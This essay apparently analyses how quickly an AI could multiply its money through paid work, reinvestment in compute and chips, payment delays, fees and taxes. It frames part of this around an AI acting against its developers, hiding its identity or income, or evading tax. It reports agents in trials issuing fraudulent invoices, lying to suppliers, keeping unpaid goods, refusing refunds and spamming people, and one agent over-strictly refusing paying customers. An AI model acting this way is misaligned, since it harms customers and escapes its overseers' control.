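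The benchmark results give some support to the lower figure of $20. A $600 project that Opus 4.8 completes for $50 or less returns at least 12 times its cost, but failures on other projects cancel most or all of that gain. The illustration therefore holds only for an AI that is cheap to run and rarely fails at the work it takes on.

The AI also needs clients to keep paying human rates. As long as people do most of the work, a client's alternative to hiring the AI is often to hire a person, so the AI can charge almost as much as a person would. With $1,000, it could rent one H100 for about 15 days and would take on too few jobs to change wages or compute rental prices. These are good reasons to expect a wide gap between wages and compute costs at the start.

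Competition could close the gap between what a chip earns and what it costs to rent, by pushing earnings down and rents up. Other people can run AI models on similar chips and offer the same work for less, as Dean Ball expects to happen with online gig work. By early 2026, pay per contract for generative AI work on Upwork had fallen 13% in a year, according to 虎嗅网. If a chip could reliably earn $20 an hour, more people would want to rent one, and owners could raise the rent well above $2.

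If many renters could make $20 an hour from an H100, they would have bid its rent far above $2.74 an hour. The low rent suggests that most can't, or that competition forces them to pass the savings on to their customers. An AI could still do much better than the typical renter if it were more capable than the models available to everyone else, or better at finding jobs that those models can do. Its advantage would shrink as others caught up.

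A large AI would also move prices by itself. With $1 billion at October's rents, it could hire about half a million H100s for a month, and would need to find paid work for all of them. The case for a wide gap is therefore much stronger for the first few doublings than for the last.

80,000 Hours doesn't expect human rates to last either, and predicts in the same article that billions of AI workers will be available for tens of cents an hour. At 50 cents an hour, a chip that costs $2 an hour has to do the work of four people to break even, and the work of 40 for R to be 10.

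## What AI agents have earned in trials

The Remote Labor Index gives agents a client and a brief, but an AI that relied on its own earnings would also have to find clients. In several trials since 2025, agents have started with real or simulated money and instructions to make a profit. Agents that had real money and had to find their own customers lost some of it, while agents running a simulated vending machine multiplied their money as much as 31-fold in a year. Neither result translates directly into a growth rate.

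### Three days with real money

In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got $350, a computer and an existing iPhone app with 61 users, and had 24 hours to expand the business. It spent $99.50 on paid testers, gained five users and sold nothing. It lost $447 in total, so running the model presumably cost about $350. Websites' bot defences kept blocking the agent, so it spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free.

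The same group then ran a larger trial, which it reported in September as *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven leading models each got $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on *inference* (running the models). No customer paid them, so R was 0.

Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the 72 hours, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. Their paid ads appeared 76 times, and their websites had 11 genuine visitors. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix companies' web pages within 48 hours and got no reply to its first 20 messages. Grok 4.5 started a résumé-rewriting service and emailed job seekers so often that one complained publicly. Two agents billed strangers a total of $12,431 for work nobody had ordered, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Counting those invoices as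 revenue would have put R at 3.9, so an estimate should count only money that customers have paid.

Inference cost about $400 per agent, more than the $300 each one started with, but the agents didn't have to pay for it. If they had, they would have run out of money after about two days. At that rate, an AI with $1,000 would run out in less than a week.

Agents made some sales in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a trial from December 2026, but all 15 of their companies lost money. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, held the trial. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies, with $1,000 per company, and ran them for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages, required delivery within 24 hours, and excluded anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

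The table compares the three trials. Revenue in the Andon Labs rows comes from *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), and spending is revenue plus the loss.

| Trial | Starting money | Revenue | Spending without compute | Compute | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 hours | $350 | $0 | $100 | about $350 | 0 |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven models, 72 hours | $2,100 | $0 | $360 | about $2,800 | 0 |
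| Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2, 77 hours | $5,000 | $698 | $1,711 | unpublished | 0.41 before compute |
| Andon Labs, Gemini 4 Neon, 77 hours | $5,000 | $128 | $1,410 | unpublished | 0.09 before compute |
| Andon Labs, GPT-6.2 Astra, 77 hours | $5,000 | $0 | $447 | unpublished | 0 |

Across all 15 companies, R was 0.23 before counting compute costs. If inference cost as much per hour as in the Bottleneck Labs trial, R would fall to about 0.08, though token prices and usage differ between models. The companies lost only 18% of their money because the agents left three-quarters of it unspent.

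Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least, although it sold nothing. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, a conclusion that 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) attributes more to pessimism than to data. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf.

Fable 5.2's results are more useful for estimating R because it made 11 of the 12 sales. Its best company sold builders the energy-code reports they need for permits. That company took in $316 and spent $450, so R was 0.70 before compute. Another company, which sold funeral programmes printed the same day, took in $338 and spent $841.

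All 12 sales came through Google advertisements. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the clicks Fable 5.2 paid for led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable 5.2 had reached 4% with the same spending, its revenue would have been about $1,640 and its R would have been 0.96. That would have removed most of the loss, but the companies would still have had to pay for compute.

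### Why three days is a weak test

Suppose a business spends $1,000 on a website and advertising, and its customers pay $2,000 a month later. Its R is 2, but after three days its accounts would show $1,000 spent and no revenue. A trial has to last at least one full cycle, and preferably several, to measure R. The energy-code reports suit a short trial because customers buy them online and get them within a day. Repairing a company's web pages is much less suitable because the client first has to trust a stranger.

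A new business also has one-time costs, such as building a website and testing advertisements to find out which ones work. After a few weeks it could drop the bad advertisements, and some early customers might come back or recommend it. An owner of several businesses could also close the worst ones. If Fable 5.2 had run only the energy-code company, its R would have been 0.70 instead of 0.41.

With so few sales, luck matters a lot. The energy-code company made four sales at an average of $79. Two more, with no extra spending, would have raised its R to 1.05. The trial also took place just before Christmas, which probably helped the company selling Santa-themed products and may have hurt others.

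None of these trials tested people under the same conditions. Many human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so a loss over that period is weak evidence that agents are worse at business than people.

But a longer trial would cost more. At the inference costs in the larger Bottleneck Labs trial, each agent would use about $4,000 of compute in a month. An agent that has to wait for replies can save money by sleeping, so the long sleeps may have been sensible.

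### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests agents over a much longer period, but in a simulation. An agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices, restocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers sometimes demand refunds. Its score is the money in its account at the end.

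Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $8,018 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports the $11,182 as the result of a competition between agents, but Andon Labs lists it for Opus 5 running a machine alone.) By September 2026 the best average was GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, about four times that average.

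Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the compute cost of a simulated year, at the developers' token prices, at $810 for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428. Subtracting the compute cost and the initial $500 leaves a profit of $14,205 for GPT-6 Astra and $13,824 for GPT-6 Sol.

The balances may already include a charge for compute. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens in the agent's instructions. If the simulation deducts that charge, also subtracting the developers' prices counts compute twice and understates the profit. Either way, these agents made a profit after compute costs, but only in simulated money.

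The simulation doesn't test whether agents can attract customers, which is where they failed in the real trials. The agent starts with a vending machine already in place on a busy street, where it gets customers without advertising. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score in the simulation, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the real trials. Fable 5.2 sold the most in the real trials but came 12th in the simulation, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recognised the test and suspected that suppliers and complaints were part of it. It also ordered too little at a time to get wholesale prices. Its low score may be due as much to its suspicion as to its ability.

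Competition lowers the simulated profits too. When three agents ran machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol's average balance fell from $14,428 to $10,530 and Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930. Opus 5.5's fell less, from $9,235 to $8,094. Some of the profit depends on behaviour that real suppliers and customers might not tolerate for a year. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds.

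### Extrapolating from a small base

GPT-6 Astra's money grew 31-fold in a year, or almost five doublings. If growth continued at that rate, the money would multiply a million-fold in about four years. Because the agents start with $500, that means reaching $500 million. The next table shows the same calculation for other results, alongside the time needed if the yearly profit stayed constant.

| Result | Balance after one year | Multiple of $500 | Million-fold increase if the multiple repeats each year | Million-fold increase if the profit stays constant |
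|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 16 | 5.0 years | 67,000 years |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 | 4.4 years | 47,000 years |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 | 4.0 years | 33,000 years |
| Strong human strategy | $63,000 | 126 | 2.9 years | 8,000 years |

For a single vending machine, the last column is much more accurate. The machine has a limited number of customers, so once the agent has enough money to keep it stocked, extra money earns nothing. GPT-6 Astra averaged $41 a day in profit. At that rate, its balance would grow 16-fold in the first six months, from $500 to about $8,000, but less than double in the next six. In a second year, the balance would roughly double instead of growing another 31-fold.

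The multiple also depends on how much money the agent started with. With $5,000 instead of $500, the same agent running the same machine would finish with about $20,000, a fourfold increase. A multiple earned on a small sum can't be used as a growth rate unless ten times the money would have earned ten times the profit.

An agent allowed to add more machines might grow its money much faster than the 31-fold figure suggests. If each new machine needed only $500 and earned $41 a day, its money would grow 8% a day and double in about nine days. A million-fold increase would then take 175 days. But the agent would need a million machines by the end, each in a location as good as the first. The simulation also provides the machine for a small daily fee, so setting up each one outside the simulation would cost far more than $500. Estimating growth from a result like this requires knowing the full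 cost of the next machine and how much it would earn.

### Shops with rent and staff

In *Project Vend* (2025), which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items below cost and gave discounts too easily. In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and customers largely eliminated the loss-making weeks.

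Even in that phase, the customers worked in the building and people handled the physical tasks. By August 2025, Andon Labs had agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. The sales total doesn't show whether the machines made a profit.

Andon Labs then moved on to shops open to the public, signing a three-year lease in San Francisco and giving an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a store, Andon Market, and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that less than two weeks after opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026)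 reports that in August 2026 the store had made sales but no profit. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Until Andon Labs stepped in, it had also kept on an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts.

A Stockholm café managed by an AI agent called Mona had a more promising start. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covers its first two weeks. Good early sales are only weak evidence of profit, though, because a café must also pay for rent, staff and ingredients, and an AI manager may attract curious customers who don't return.

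Even a profitable shop would be better evidence that agents can manage a business than that they can grow money quickly. At the return American grocers earn, a million-fold increase would take about two centuries. Online businesses have shorter cycles, so their results matter more for estimates of fast growth.

### Finding an agent that makes a steady profit

None of these real-world trials shows an agent earning a steady profit after paying for its own compute. The second phase of Project Vend and Fable 5.2's energy-code company come closest. Trading contests also give agents real money, but an agent can profit in them by luck. Someone whose agent made a steady profit might keep it secret so that others couldn't copy the business. The lack of public examples is therefore weaker evidence that agents can't earn a steady profit than a series of failed trials would be.

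The best current estimate of R depends on whether the agent has to find its own customers. Agents that had to find them earned between $0 and $0.41 per dollar of spending, and the Andon Labs trial didn't count compute as spending. On the Remote Labor Index, which supplies the projects, the newest agents come closer to breaking even. The difficulty of finding customers therefore seems to be a large part of why R is below 1.

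But one profitable business could be enough, because an AI could then put all its money into it. Fifteen losses don't rule out finding one, since even if 18% of such companies were profitable, 15 losses in a row would happen about one time in 20. However, an AI with $1,000 could afford only one attempt, because the Andon Labs companies lost $183 on average, and compute at Bottleneck Labs' rate would have added about $430 each.

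The trials also gave agents a bank account, a way to take card payments and people to handle legal matters, all of which an AI acting against its developers' wishes might lack. But the agents' returns were low partly because they followed rules that such an AI might ignore. GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly, and Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a form.

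Future models may need only a modest improvement to become profitable. With three-day cycles and full reinvestment, even an R of 1.2 would multiply the stake a million-fold within a year, provided R stayed that high as the stake grew. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month, but newer models don't always do better. Opus 5.5, for example, earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs concludes that models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

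## Adding payment delays, fees, taxes and fixed costs

An AI can't count on three-day cycles, because few clients pay that fast. A cycle ends only when the AI can spend the revenue, so a day spent waiting for payment slows growth as much as a day spent working.

### Waiting for the client to pay

Suppose a job costs $150, takes a day and pays $600. These are roughly the figures for Claude Fable 5 on an average Remote Labor Index project, generously assuming it never fails. R is 4, so a million-fold increase takes just under 10 cycles.

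| When the client pays | Cycle | Million-fold increase | Million-fold increase if the AI works ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the work is done | 1 day | 10 days | 1 day |
| 14 days later | 15 days | 150 days | 141 days |
| 30 days later | 31 days | 309 days | 300 days |

When clients take 14 days to pay, working ten times faster reduces the total time by only about 6%. The AI has spent all its money on the first jobs and can't buy more compute until the clients pay, so it sits idle for 14 days out of 15, and working faster shortens only the remaining day.

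T includes the wait for payment as well as the time spent working. If an agent quadruples its money with each one-hour job but waits 14 days to be paid, growing the money a million-fold takes 10 cycles, or about 140 days, rather than 10 hours.

Accountants have a standard measure for this, the *cash conversion cycle*:

days goods stay in stock + days customers take to pay − days the company takes to pay its suppliers

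For an AI that sells its work, unfinished jobs take the place of stock. In the second row of the table, the cycle is 1 + 14 − 0 = 15 days. The last term is zero because the AI pays for compute on the day it uses it.

### Payout times on real platforms

On Upwork, a freelance marketplace, a client must deposit the money for a fixed-price job before work starts, but the freelancer can't withdraw it yet. According to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*, the client has up to 14 days to review the finished work, and a five-day security hold follows. A one-day job therefore has a cycle of 6 to 20 days, or longer if the client asks for changes, because the review period restarts when the freelancer resubmits.

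Hourly work isn't much faster. Upwork bills it by the week and releases the money ten days after the week ends, so pay for a Monday's work arrives 16 days later. Upwork also keeps between 0% and 15% of what the freelancer earns, depending on the contract. On Fiverr, a rival marketplace, most sellers wait 14 days after the buyer accepts the work and give up 20% of the price, according to Ruul's *How does payment work on Fiverr?*

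An AI with its own website could take card payments instead. Stripe's *Receive payouts* lists a payout delay of two business days for American businesses, although the first payout typically takes 7 to 14 days. Stripe's fee starts at 2.9% plus 30 cents per payment, according to *Pricing built for any business model*.

App stores are much slower. Apple's *Overview of receiving payments* promises developers payment within 45 days of the end of the fiscal month in which a sale took place. Money from a sale early in the month can therefore take about 75 days to arrive. Apple's *App Store Small Business Program* sets the commission at 15% for developers who make up to $1 million a year. Above that, the standard rate was 30% in 2020. Apple (2026) has since announced a rate of 26% for the European Union.

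The next table applies these terms to the same one-day job. It assumes a 10% Upwork fee and an App Store sale in the middle of the month, and it allows for weekends in the card payments. It excludes the time banks take to transfer the money.

| How the AI gets paid | Wait | Fee | R after the fee | Million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment through Stripe | 3 days | 3% | 3.9 | 41 days |
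| Upwork, client approves at once | 5 days | 10% | 3.6 | 65 days |
| Fiverr, buyer accepts at once | 14 days | 20% | 3.2 | 178 days |
| Upwork, client never responds | 19 days | 10% | 3.6 | 216 days |
| Apple's App Store | 60 days | 15% | 3.4 | 689 days |

Selling the same work at the same price takes 17 times as long to multiply money through the App Store as through card payments, nearly all because of the longer wait for payment. Paying the 30% commission after the stake reaches $1 million would add about two months to the time in the last row.

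Some platforms let sellers pay to get their money sooner. Fiverr's *Your earnings page* describes an option for eligible sellers to skip the clearing period for a 1% fee. In the example, that would cut the time needed for a million-fold increase from 178 days to 12. An AI growing this fast should be willing to pay far more than 1%. If the alternative is a 14-day wait, immediate payment is worth up to 73% of its revenue with R at 4, and up to 16% with R at 1.2. Both figures assume that the AI can put the money into new jobs as soon as it arrives.

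### Payment in digital currency

A *stablecoin* is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, lists how long it waits before treating a transfer as final. The wait ranges from under a second to several minutes on most of the networks it supports, but lasts hours on a few.

Converting between stablecoins and bank money is slower and costs more. Researchers at the Bank of Italy moved money from a bank account into USDC, sent it abroad, converted it into local currency and withdrew it. This took from under 20 minutes to two business days, according to PYMNTS's *Italy's Central Bank Finds Stablecoins Still Can't Beat Traditional Payments*. According to Payment Expert's *Bank of Italy finds no systematic cost advantage for stablecoin remittances* (2026), it cost 0.30% to 8.96% of the sum, mostly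 because of the conversions. If an AI paid the highest cost in every cycle, a million-fold increase would take 10.7 cycles instead of 10 at R = 4, and 156 instead of 76 at R = 1.2.

An AI could avoid the conversions by spending the same currency it earns. Base's *Pay for services with x402* describes a system that lets agents pay for online services with stablecoins, one request at a time, with each purchase taking seconds. If an AI could both sell its work and buy its compute this way, it would hardly have to wait for payment.

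But faster transfers don't speed up clients' reviews. Most of the 19 days on Upwork goes to the client's review, and the rest is a hold against fraud and *chargebacks*, in which a customer gets a card payment reversed. Stripe's *Stablecoin payments* says these payments can't lead to chargebacks. That protects the seller, but a buyer who can't reverse a payment has more reason to inspect a $600 project before paying. Instant payment therefore suits small automated purchases, such as a single request for data, better than large projects.

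Stripe also limits each stablecoin payment to $10,000. This hardly matters to an AI with $1,000, but one taking in $1 billion would need at least 100,000 payments.

### Buying compute on credit

An AI can also shorten its cycle by paying for compute later. If its provider bills it 10 days after it uses the compute, the cash conversion cycle in the example falls from 15 days to 1 + 14 − 10 = 5 days, and the million-fold increase takes 50 days instead of 150.

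To grow that fast, the AI has to order compute before it has the money. Say it has $150 and starts its first job on day 0. On day 5 it orders $600 more compute, so it owes $750 and has $150 in the bank. The second bill is due on day 15, and the AI plans to pay it with the $600 its first client should pay that day. If the client pays a week late, the AI misses the second bill even though its business is profitable. The provider may then cut off its compute, leaving it unable to finish the work that would have paid the debt.

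If the provider waits 15 days or more for its money, the cash conversion cycle is zero or negative. The AI then gets paid by the time it has to pay, and in principle needs no money of its own. The provider's credit limit now restricts how fast the AI can grow, so an estimate should use that limit in place of the stake.

New businesses usually get little credit. Stripe, for example, lends to some of its users, but new ones aren't eligible immediately. An AI that has to hide who or what it is would probably find borrowing even harder. Some providers also want payment in advance, which lengthens the cycle.

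### Fees and taxes in the growth formula

A platform takes its fee from revenue, while a tax on profit applies only to what remains after costs. If the fee is a share f of revenue and the tax is a share t of profit, the growth factor becomes

G = 1 + b(1 − t)((1 − f)R − 1)

With no fee and no tax, this formula is the same as the one used so far. The US federal tax on company profits is 21%. In the example, the AI makes a profit of $450 on each job that costs it $150, and pays $94.50 of that profit in tax. This reduces G from 4 to 3.37, so a million-fold increase takes 11.4 cycles instead of 10. With a 14-day wait for payment, it takes 171 days instead of 150.

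This assumes that the AI pays tax at the end of every cycle. PayPal's *How to get paid as a freelancer in 2026* explains that American freelancers usually pay estimated tax every quarter, so the AI could reinvest the money until then. If it pays tax every 90 days, the increase takes 155 days. If the AI is paid the same day, it could reach $1 billion before its first tax payment, but would then owe about $210 million. An AI that hides its income may pay no tax, in which case t is 0.

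Fees and taxes matter far more when margins are thin. The table gives the number of cycles that a million-fold increase takes.

| R | No fee or tax | 21% tax on profit | 10% fee on revenue | 20% fee on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 76 | 94 | 180 | never |
| 2 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 29 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.6 |

At R = 10, a 20% fee adds about a tenth to the time. At R = 1.2, the same fee makes growth impossible, because each dollar spent brings in $1.20 and the platform takes 24 cents, leaving 96 cents. A fee on revenue wipes out the profit if it is at least as large as the profit margin, so an app that pays a 30% commission needs a margin above 30% (an R above 1.43) before it earns anything. A tax on profit can slow growth a lot but can't turn a profit into a loss.

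Stripe's fixed 30-cent charge takes a larger share of smaller sales. The whole card fee comes to 3% of a $600 job, 9% of a $5 sale and 33% of a $1 sale. An AI that plans to earn money from millions of tiny payments therefore needs a cheaper way to collect them. According to Stablecoin Insider's *How to Accept Stablecoin Payments on Stripe (2026)* (2026), Stripe charges 1.5% for stablecoin payments, which would be less than 2 cents on a $1 sale.

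### The break-even stake

Some costs stay the same however much money the AI has, such as a monthly software subscription or the rent for a server that runs day and night. If these *fixed costs* come to F per cycle, a stake S changes in one cycle to

new stake = S + b(R − 1)S − F

The stake grows only if b(R − 1)S is larger than F. The smallest stake that can cover the fixed costs, the *break-even stake*, is therefore

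break-even stake = F ÷ (b(R − 1))

With 30-day cycles, $300 a month of fixed costs, R = 1.2 and full reinvestment, the break-even stake is 300 ÷ 0.2 = $1,500. An AI that starts with $1,000 makes $200 in the first month, pays $300, and has $900 left. The next month it makes $180, and its losses keep growing as its stake shrinks. After six months it has $7.

Without the fixed costs, this AI would reach $1 billion in an estimated 6.2 years. When R is 4, the break-even stake is only $100, and the fixed costs barely slow the growth of a $1,000 stake.

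Payment delays also raise the break-even stake, because the AI has to cover its fixed costs while it waits. With fixed costs of $300 a month and R = 1.2, the break-even stake is $750 for 15-day cycles and $2,250 for 45-day cycles. A 10% fee reduces R from 1.2 to 1.08, which raises the break-even stake for 30-day cycles from $1,500 to $3,750. Tax doesn't change the break-even stake if the AI can deduct its fixed costs, because it has no profit to tax at break-even.

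The compute an agent uses to think can be a large fixed cost. In Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, compute came to about $4,000 a month per agent. If an AI had to spend that much to run its business, on top of the compute for each job, it would need a stake of $20,000 to break even with 30-day cycles at R = 1.2, or $1,333 at R = 4. An AI with $1,000 would fail in both cases. The estimate must count each dollar of compute only once, either in R or in the fixed costs.

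### Why the first thousands may be the slowest

An AI that starts just above its break-even stake grows very slowly at first, because most of its earnings go to fixed costs. In the example with a break-even stake of $1,500, an AI that starts with $1,600 earns only $20 after costs in its first month.

| Stake | Time to double |
|---|---|
| $1,600 to $3,200 | 15.5 months |
| $3,200 to $6,400 | 5.8 months |
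| $6,400 to $12,800 | 4.6 months |
| $12,800 to $25,600 | 4.2 months |
| Above $1 million | 3.8 months |

The first doubling takes four times as long as the later ones. The fixed costs add about 15 months to the million-fold increase, most of it before the AI reaches $3,200.

New sellers also get worse terms. Besides the slow first payout, Stripe doesn't immediately offer new users instant payouts, which usually arrive within 30 minutes. Upwork halves the ten-day wait for hourly pay only for its top-rated freelancers, and a new withdrawal method there takes three days to become active. Fiverr's *Withdrawing your earnings & managing payout methods* lists flat fees of up to $3 and minimum withdrawals of up to $30, which hardly matter to anyone moving thousands of dollars.

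The effect of the slow start depends mainly on R. At R = 4, waiting two weeks instead of three days for the first card payment adds a one-time delay of 11 days, and fixed costs are minor unless the agent is expensive to run. At R = 1.2, the same AI may never get past its first few thousand dollars unless it starts with more money. If there were no fixed costs, starting with $5,000 instead of $1,000 would save only about nine months. With fixed costs of $300 a month, the AI runs out of money within seven months if it starts with $1,000, but reaches $1 billion in about six years if it starts with $5,000.

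## Choosing what to reinvest in: rented compute, owned chips, more copies or better models

Once an AI earns more than its fixed costs, its growth depends on what it buys with the profit. In the examples so far, the AI spends the money on rented compute and earns it back from customers within one cycle. It could instead buy its own chips, or pay for research that lets it do each job with less compute.

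### The payback on a chip

Suppose a chip costs $55,000 to buy and install, and its owner rents it out for $4.50 an hour. If customers use it 80% of the time, it brings in $31,536 a year. Running it costs $8,000 a year, which leaves $23,536. The *payback period*, the time the chip takes to earn back that $55,000, is 55,000 ÷ 23,536, or about 2.3 years.

If the chip lasts five years, it also loses $11,000 of its value each year. Subtracting this leaves a profit of $12,536, a return of about 23% a year on the chip's price. At that rate, a million-fold increase takes 67 years.

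This estimate is too long for an owner who reinvests everything, because it leaves the $11,000 a year idle until the chip wears out. If the owner spends all of the $23,536 on more chips as it comes in, the money grows at a continuous rate g that satisfies

price = yearly cash × (1 − e^(−gL)) ÷ g

where L is the chip's life in years. Here g is 0.36, or 43% growth a year, and the million-fold increase takes 39 years.

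Current prices give a wide range of results. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026) puts a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer than the H100, at about $450,000, or $56,000 a chip. A larger system with 72 chips costs $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run, or about $4,500 a chip at the midpoint. One index of B200 rents was $3.68 an hour in April 2026. Another was $8.92 by December, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news article. The two indexes measure different things, so rising prices don't explain the whole gap.

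| Inputs | Payback | Yearly return on the price | Million-fold increase at that return | Million-fold increase with all cash reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 chip, $4.50 an hour, $8,000 running costs | 2.3 years | 23% | 67 years | 39 years |
| B200 at $3.68 an hour, $4,500 running costs | 2.6 years | 18% | 83 years | 47 years |
| B200 at $8.92 an hour, $4,500 running costs | 1.0 year | 84% | 23 years | 13 years |

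All three rows assume 80% use, a five-year life and constant rents. Even the fastest takes far longer than the 6.2 years that an AI with R = 1.2 and monthly cycles needs.

中财网 reports that cloud companies recover the cost of a chip in about nine months. That is about right for a $56,000 chip rented around the clock at $8.92 an hour with no running costs. With 80% use and $4,500 of running costs, the payback takes closer to 12 months. Counting only the price of the chip, which can be as low as $30,000 for a B200, would also understate the payback time, because the chip can't earn anything without the server, cooling and networking around it.

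Falling rents can also wipe out most of an owner's return. Contract rents for the H100 fell by about 20% a year between early 2023 and October 2025. If the $4.50 rent in the first example fell that fast, the return over the chip's life would drop from 23% a year to 4%. In recent reports, The Information describes falling rents, while 中财网 describes only a small one-off dip. A renter can take advantage of lower prices in the next cycle, but an owner has already paid for the chip.

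### When owning is worthwhile

Owning chips can make each hour of compute much cheaper. IntuitionLabs reports that a rack of 72 GB300 chips, a more advanced model than the B200, costs $5.7 million to buy and install. The total cost comes to $2.60 to $2.90 per chip for each hour of customer use, about a third of the December rent for a B200. Other estimates of the rack's price range from $3 million to $6.5 million.

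This hourly cost leaves out what the money could have earned elsewhere. With R = 1.2 and monthly cycles, $56,000 spent on rented compute grows to about $515,000 in a year. If the AI instead buys a B200 and rents it out at $8.92 an hour, it has about $58,000 and a used chip after a year.

An AI could also use the chip for its own jobs and save the rent. The next table compares the two choices, using the December rent and the same assumptions about use and running costs.

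| R on rented compute | Million-fold increase when renting | Million-fold increase when owning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 23 years | 13 years |
| 1.2 | 6.2 years | 11 years |
| 2 | 1.6 years | 6.4 years |

Renting leads to faster growth than owning once R is above about 1.10, a margin of 9%. At the April rent of $3.68, owning saves less, so the threshold falls to about 1.03. An AI that grows quickly should therefore rent for as long as it can find profitable work for the extra compute.

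Buying chips becomes attractive when an AI has more money than it can put into profitable jobs. Suppose it has $100 million but can put only $20 million into such jobs, and the other $80 million would sit in a bank account that pays no interest. Spending that $80 million on chips would be better, whether they return 18% or 84% a year, even though chips would be a poor use of the first $20 million. An AI might also buy chips because none are available to rent, or so that a provider can't cut it off.

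Another reason for cloud companies to own chips is that they can borrow to buy them. 中财网 reports that Nvidia has committed up to $118 billion in guarantees to support its cloud customers. In the $55,000 example, a company that borrows 80% of the price at 10% interest pays $4,400 a year in interest. It keeps $8,136 on $11,000 of its own money, a return of 74%. An AI that couldn't borrow would earn only 23%.

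An AI with $1,000 would have to double its money almost six times to buy one B200 at $56,000, and almost nine times to buy a whole server. If it later needs the money back, it will probably have to sell the hardware at a loss. IntuitionLabs cites a survey in which used H100s sold for at least 40% less than new ones.

### Adding copies

An AI that rents more compute usually runs more copies of itself, but each new copy also needs its own paying work.

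Suppose a copy costs $100 per cycle and earns $200, and there is enough work for 100 copies. With 100 copies, the AI spends $10,000 and earns $20,000, so R is 2. With 150 copies, it spends $15,000 and still earns $20,000. R is now 1.33, which looks like a healthy profit, but the last 50 copies added $5,000 in costs and no revenue. As with Coca-Cola's investments, the average return can look good even when the next dollar would earn nothing.

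Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Ten copies could write 20,000 posts, but they would earn $2,000 only if ten times as many people read them. Freelance work is easier to multiply because each copy can apply for different jobs, but copies that apply for the same jobs compete with each other.

Qu and colleagues describe three ways for copies to hold money: separate wallets, one shared wallet, and a mixed system in which each copy passes part of its surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. If that part is a fifth of the profit, b is at most 0.8. Separate wallets can leave money with copies that have no work, and a shared wallet lets the AI move that money to copies that do.

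### A fleet of servers that pay their own rent

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) simulates EternalSeedBox, a system in which each server has its own Bitcoin wallet, shares freely licensed videos, and pays €98 in rent every 30 days. When a server has enough money, it pays for a new one. The servers follow fixed rules, so the simulation tests how money spreads through a growing fleet, not whether an AI can earn any.

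A server can fund a new one only if it would have enough left to cover a set number of days of its own rent. This reserve is usually 90 days, or about €294, but ranges from 81 to 114 days depending on a "caution" setting that changes slightly with each generation. The parent pays the new server's rent for the first 30 days, then gives it 40% of the parent's remaining Bitcoin. In practice, a typical server needs about 160 days of rent, or €523, before it can fund another. A server that is about to run out sends what it has left to the richest server it can find.

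In the first run, the original server started with €10,000 and the fleet had no income, so R was 0 throughout. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one shut down on day 153. Adding servers only made the fleet spend its money faster. The €10,000 could pay for 3,061 server-days of rent, enough to run one server for more than eight years or 33 servers for about three months.

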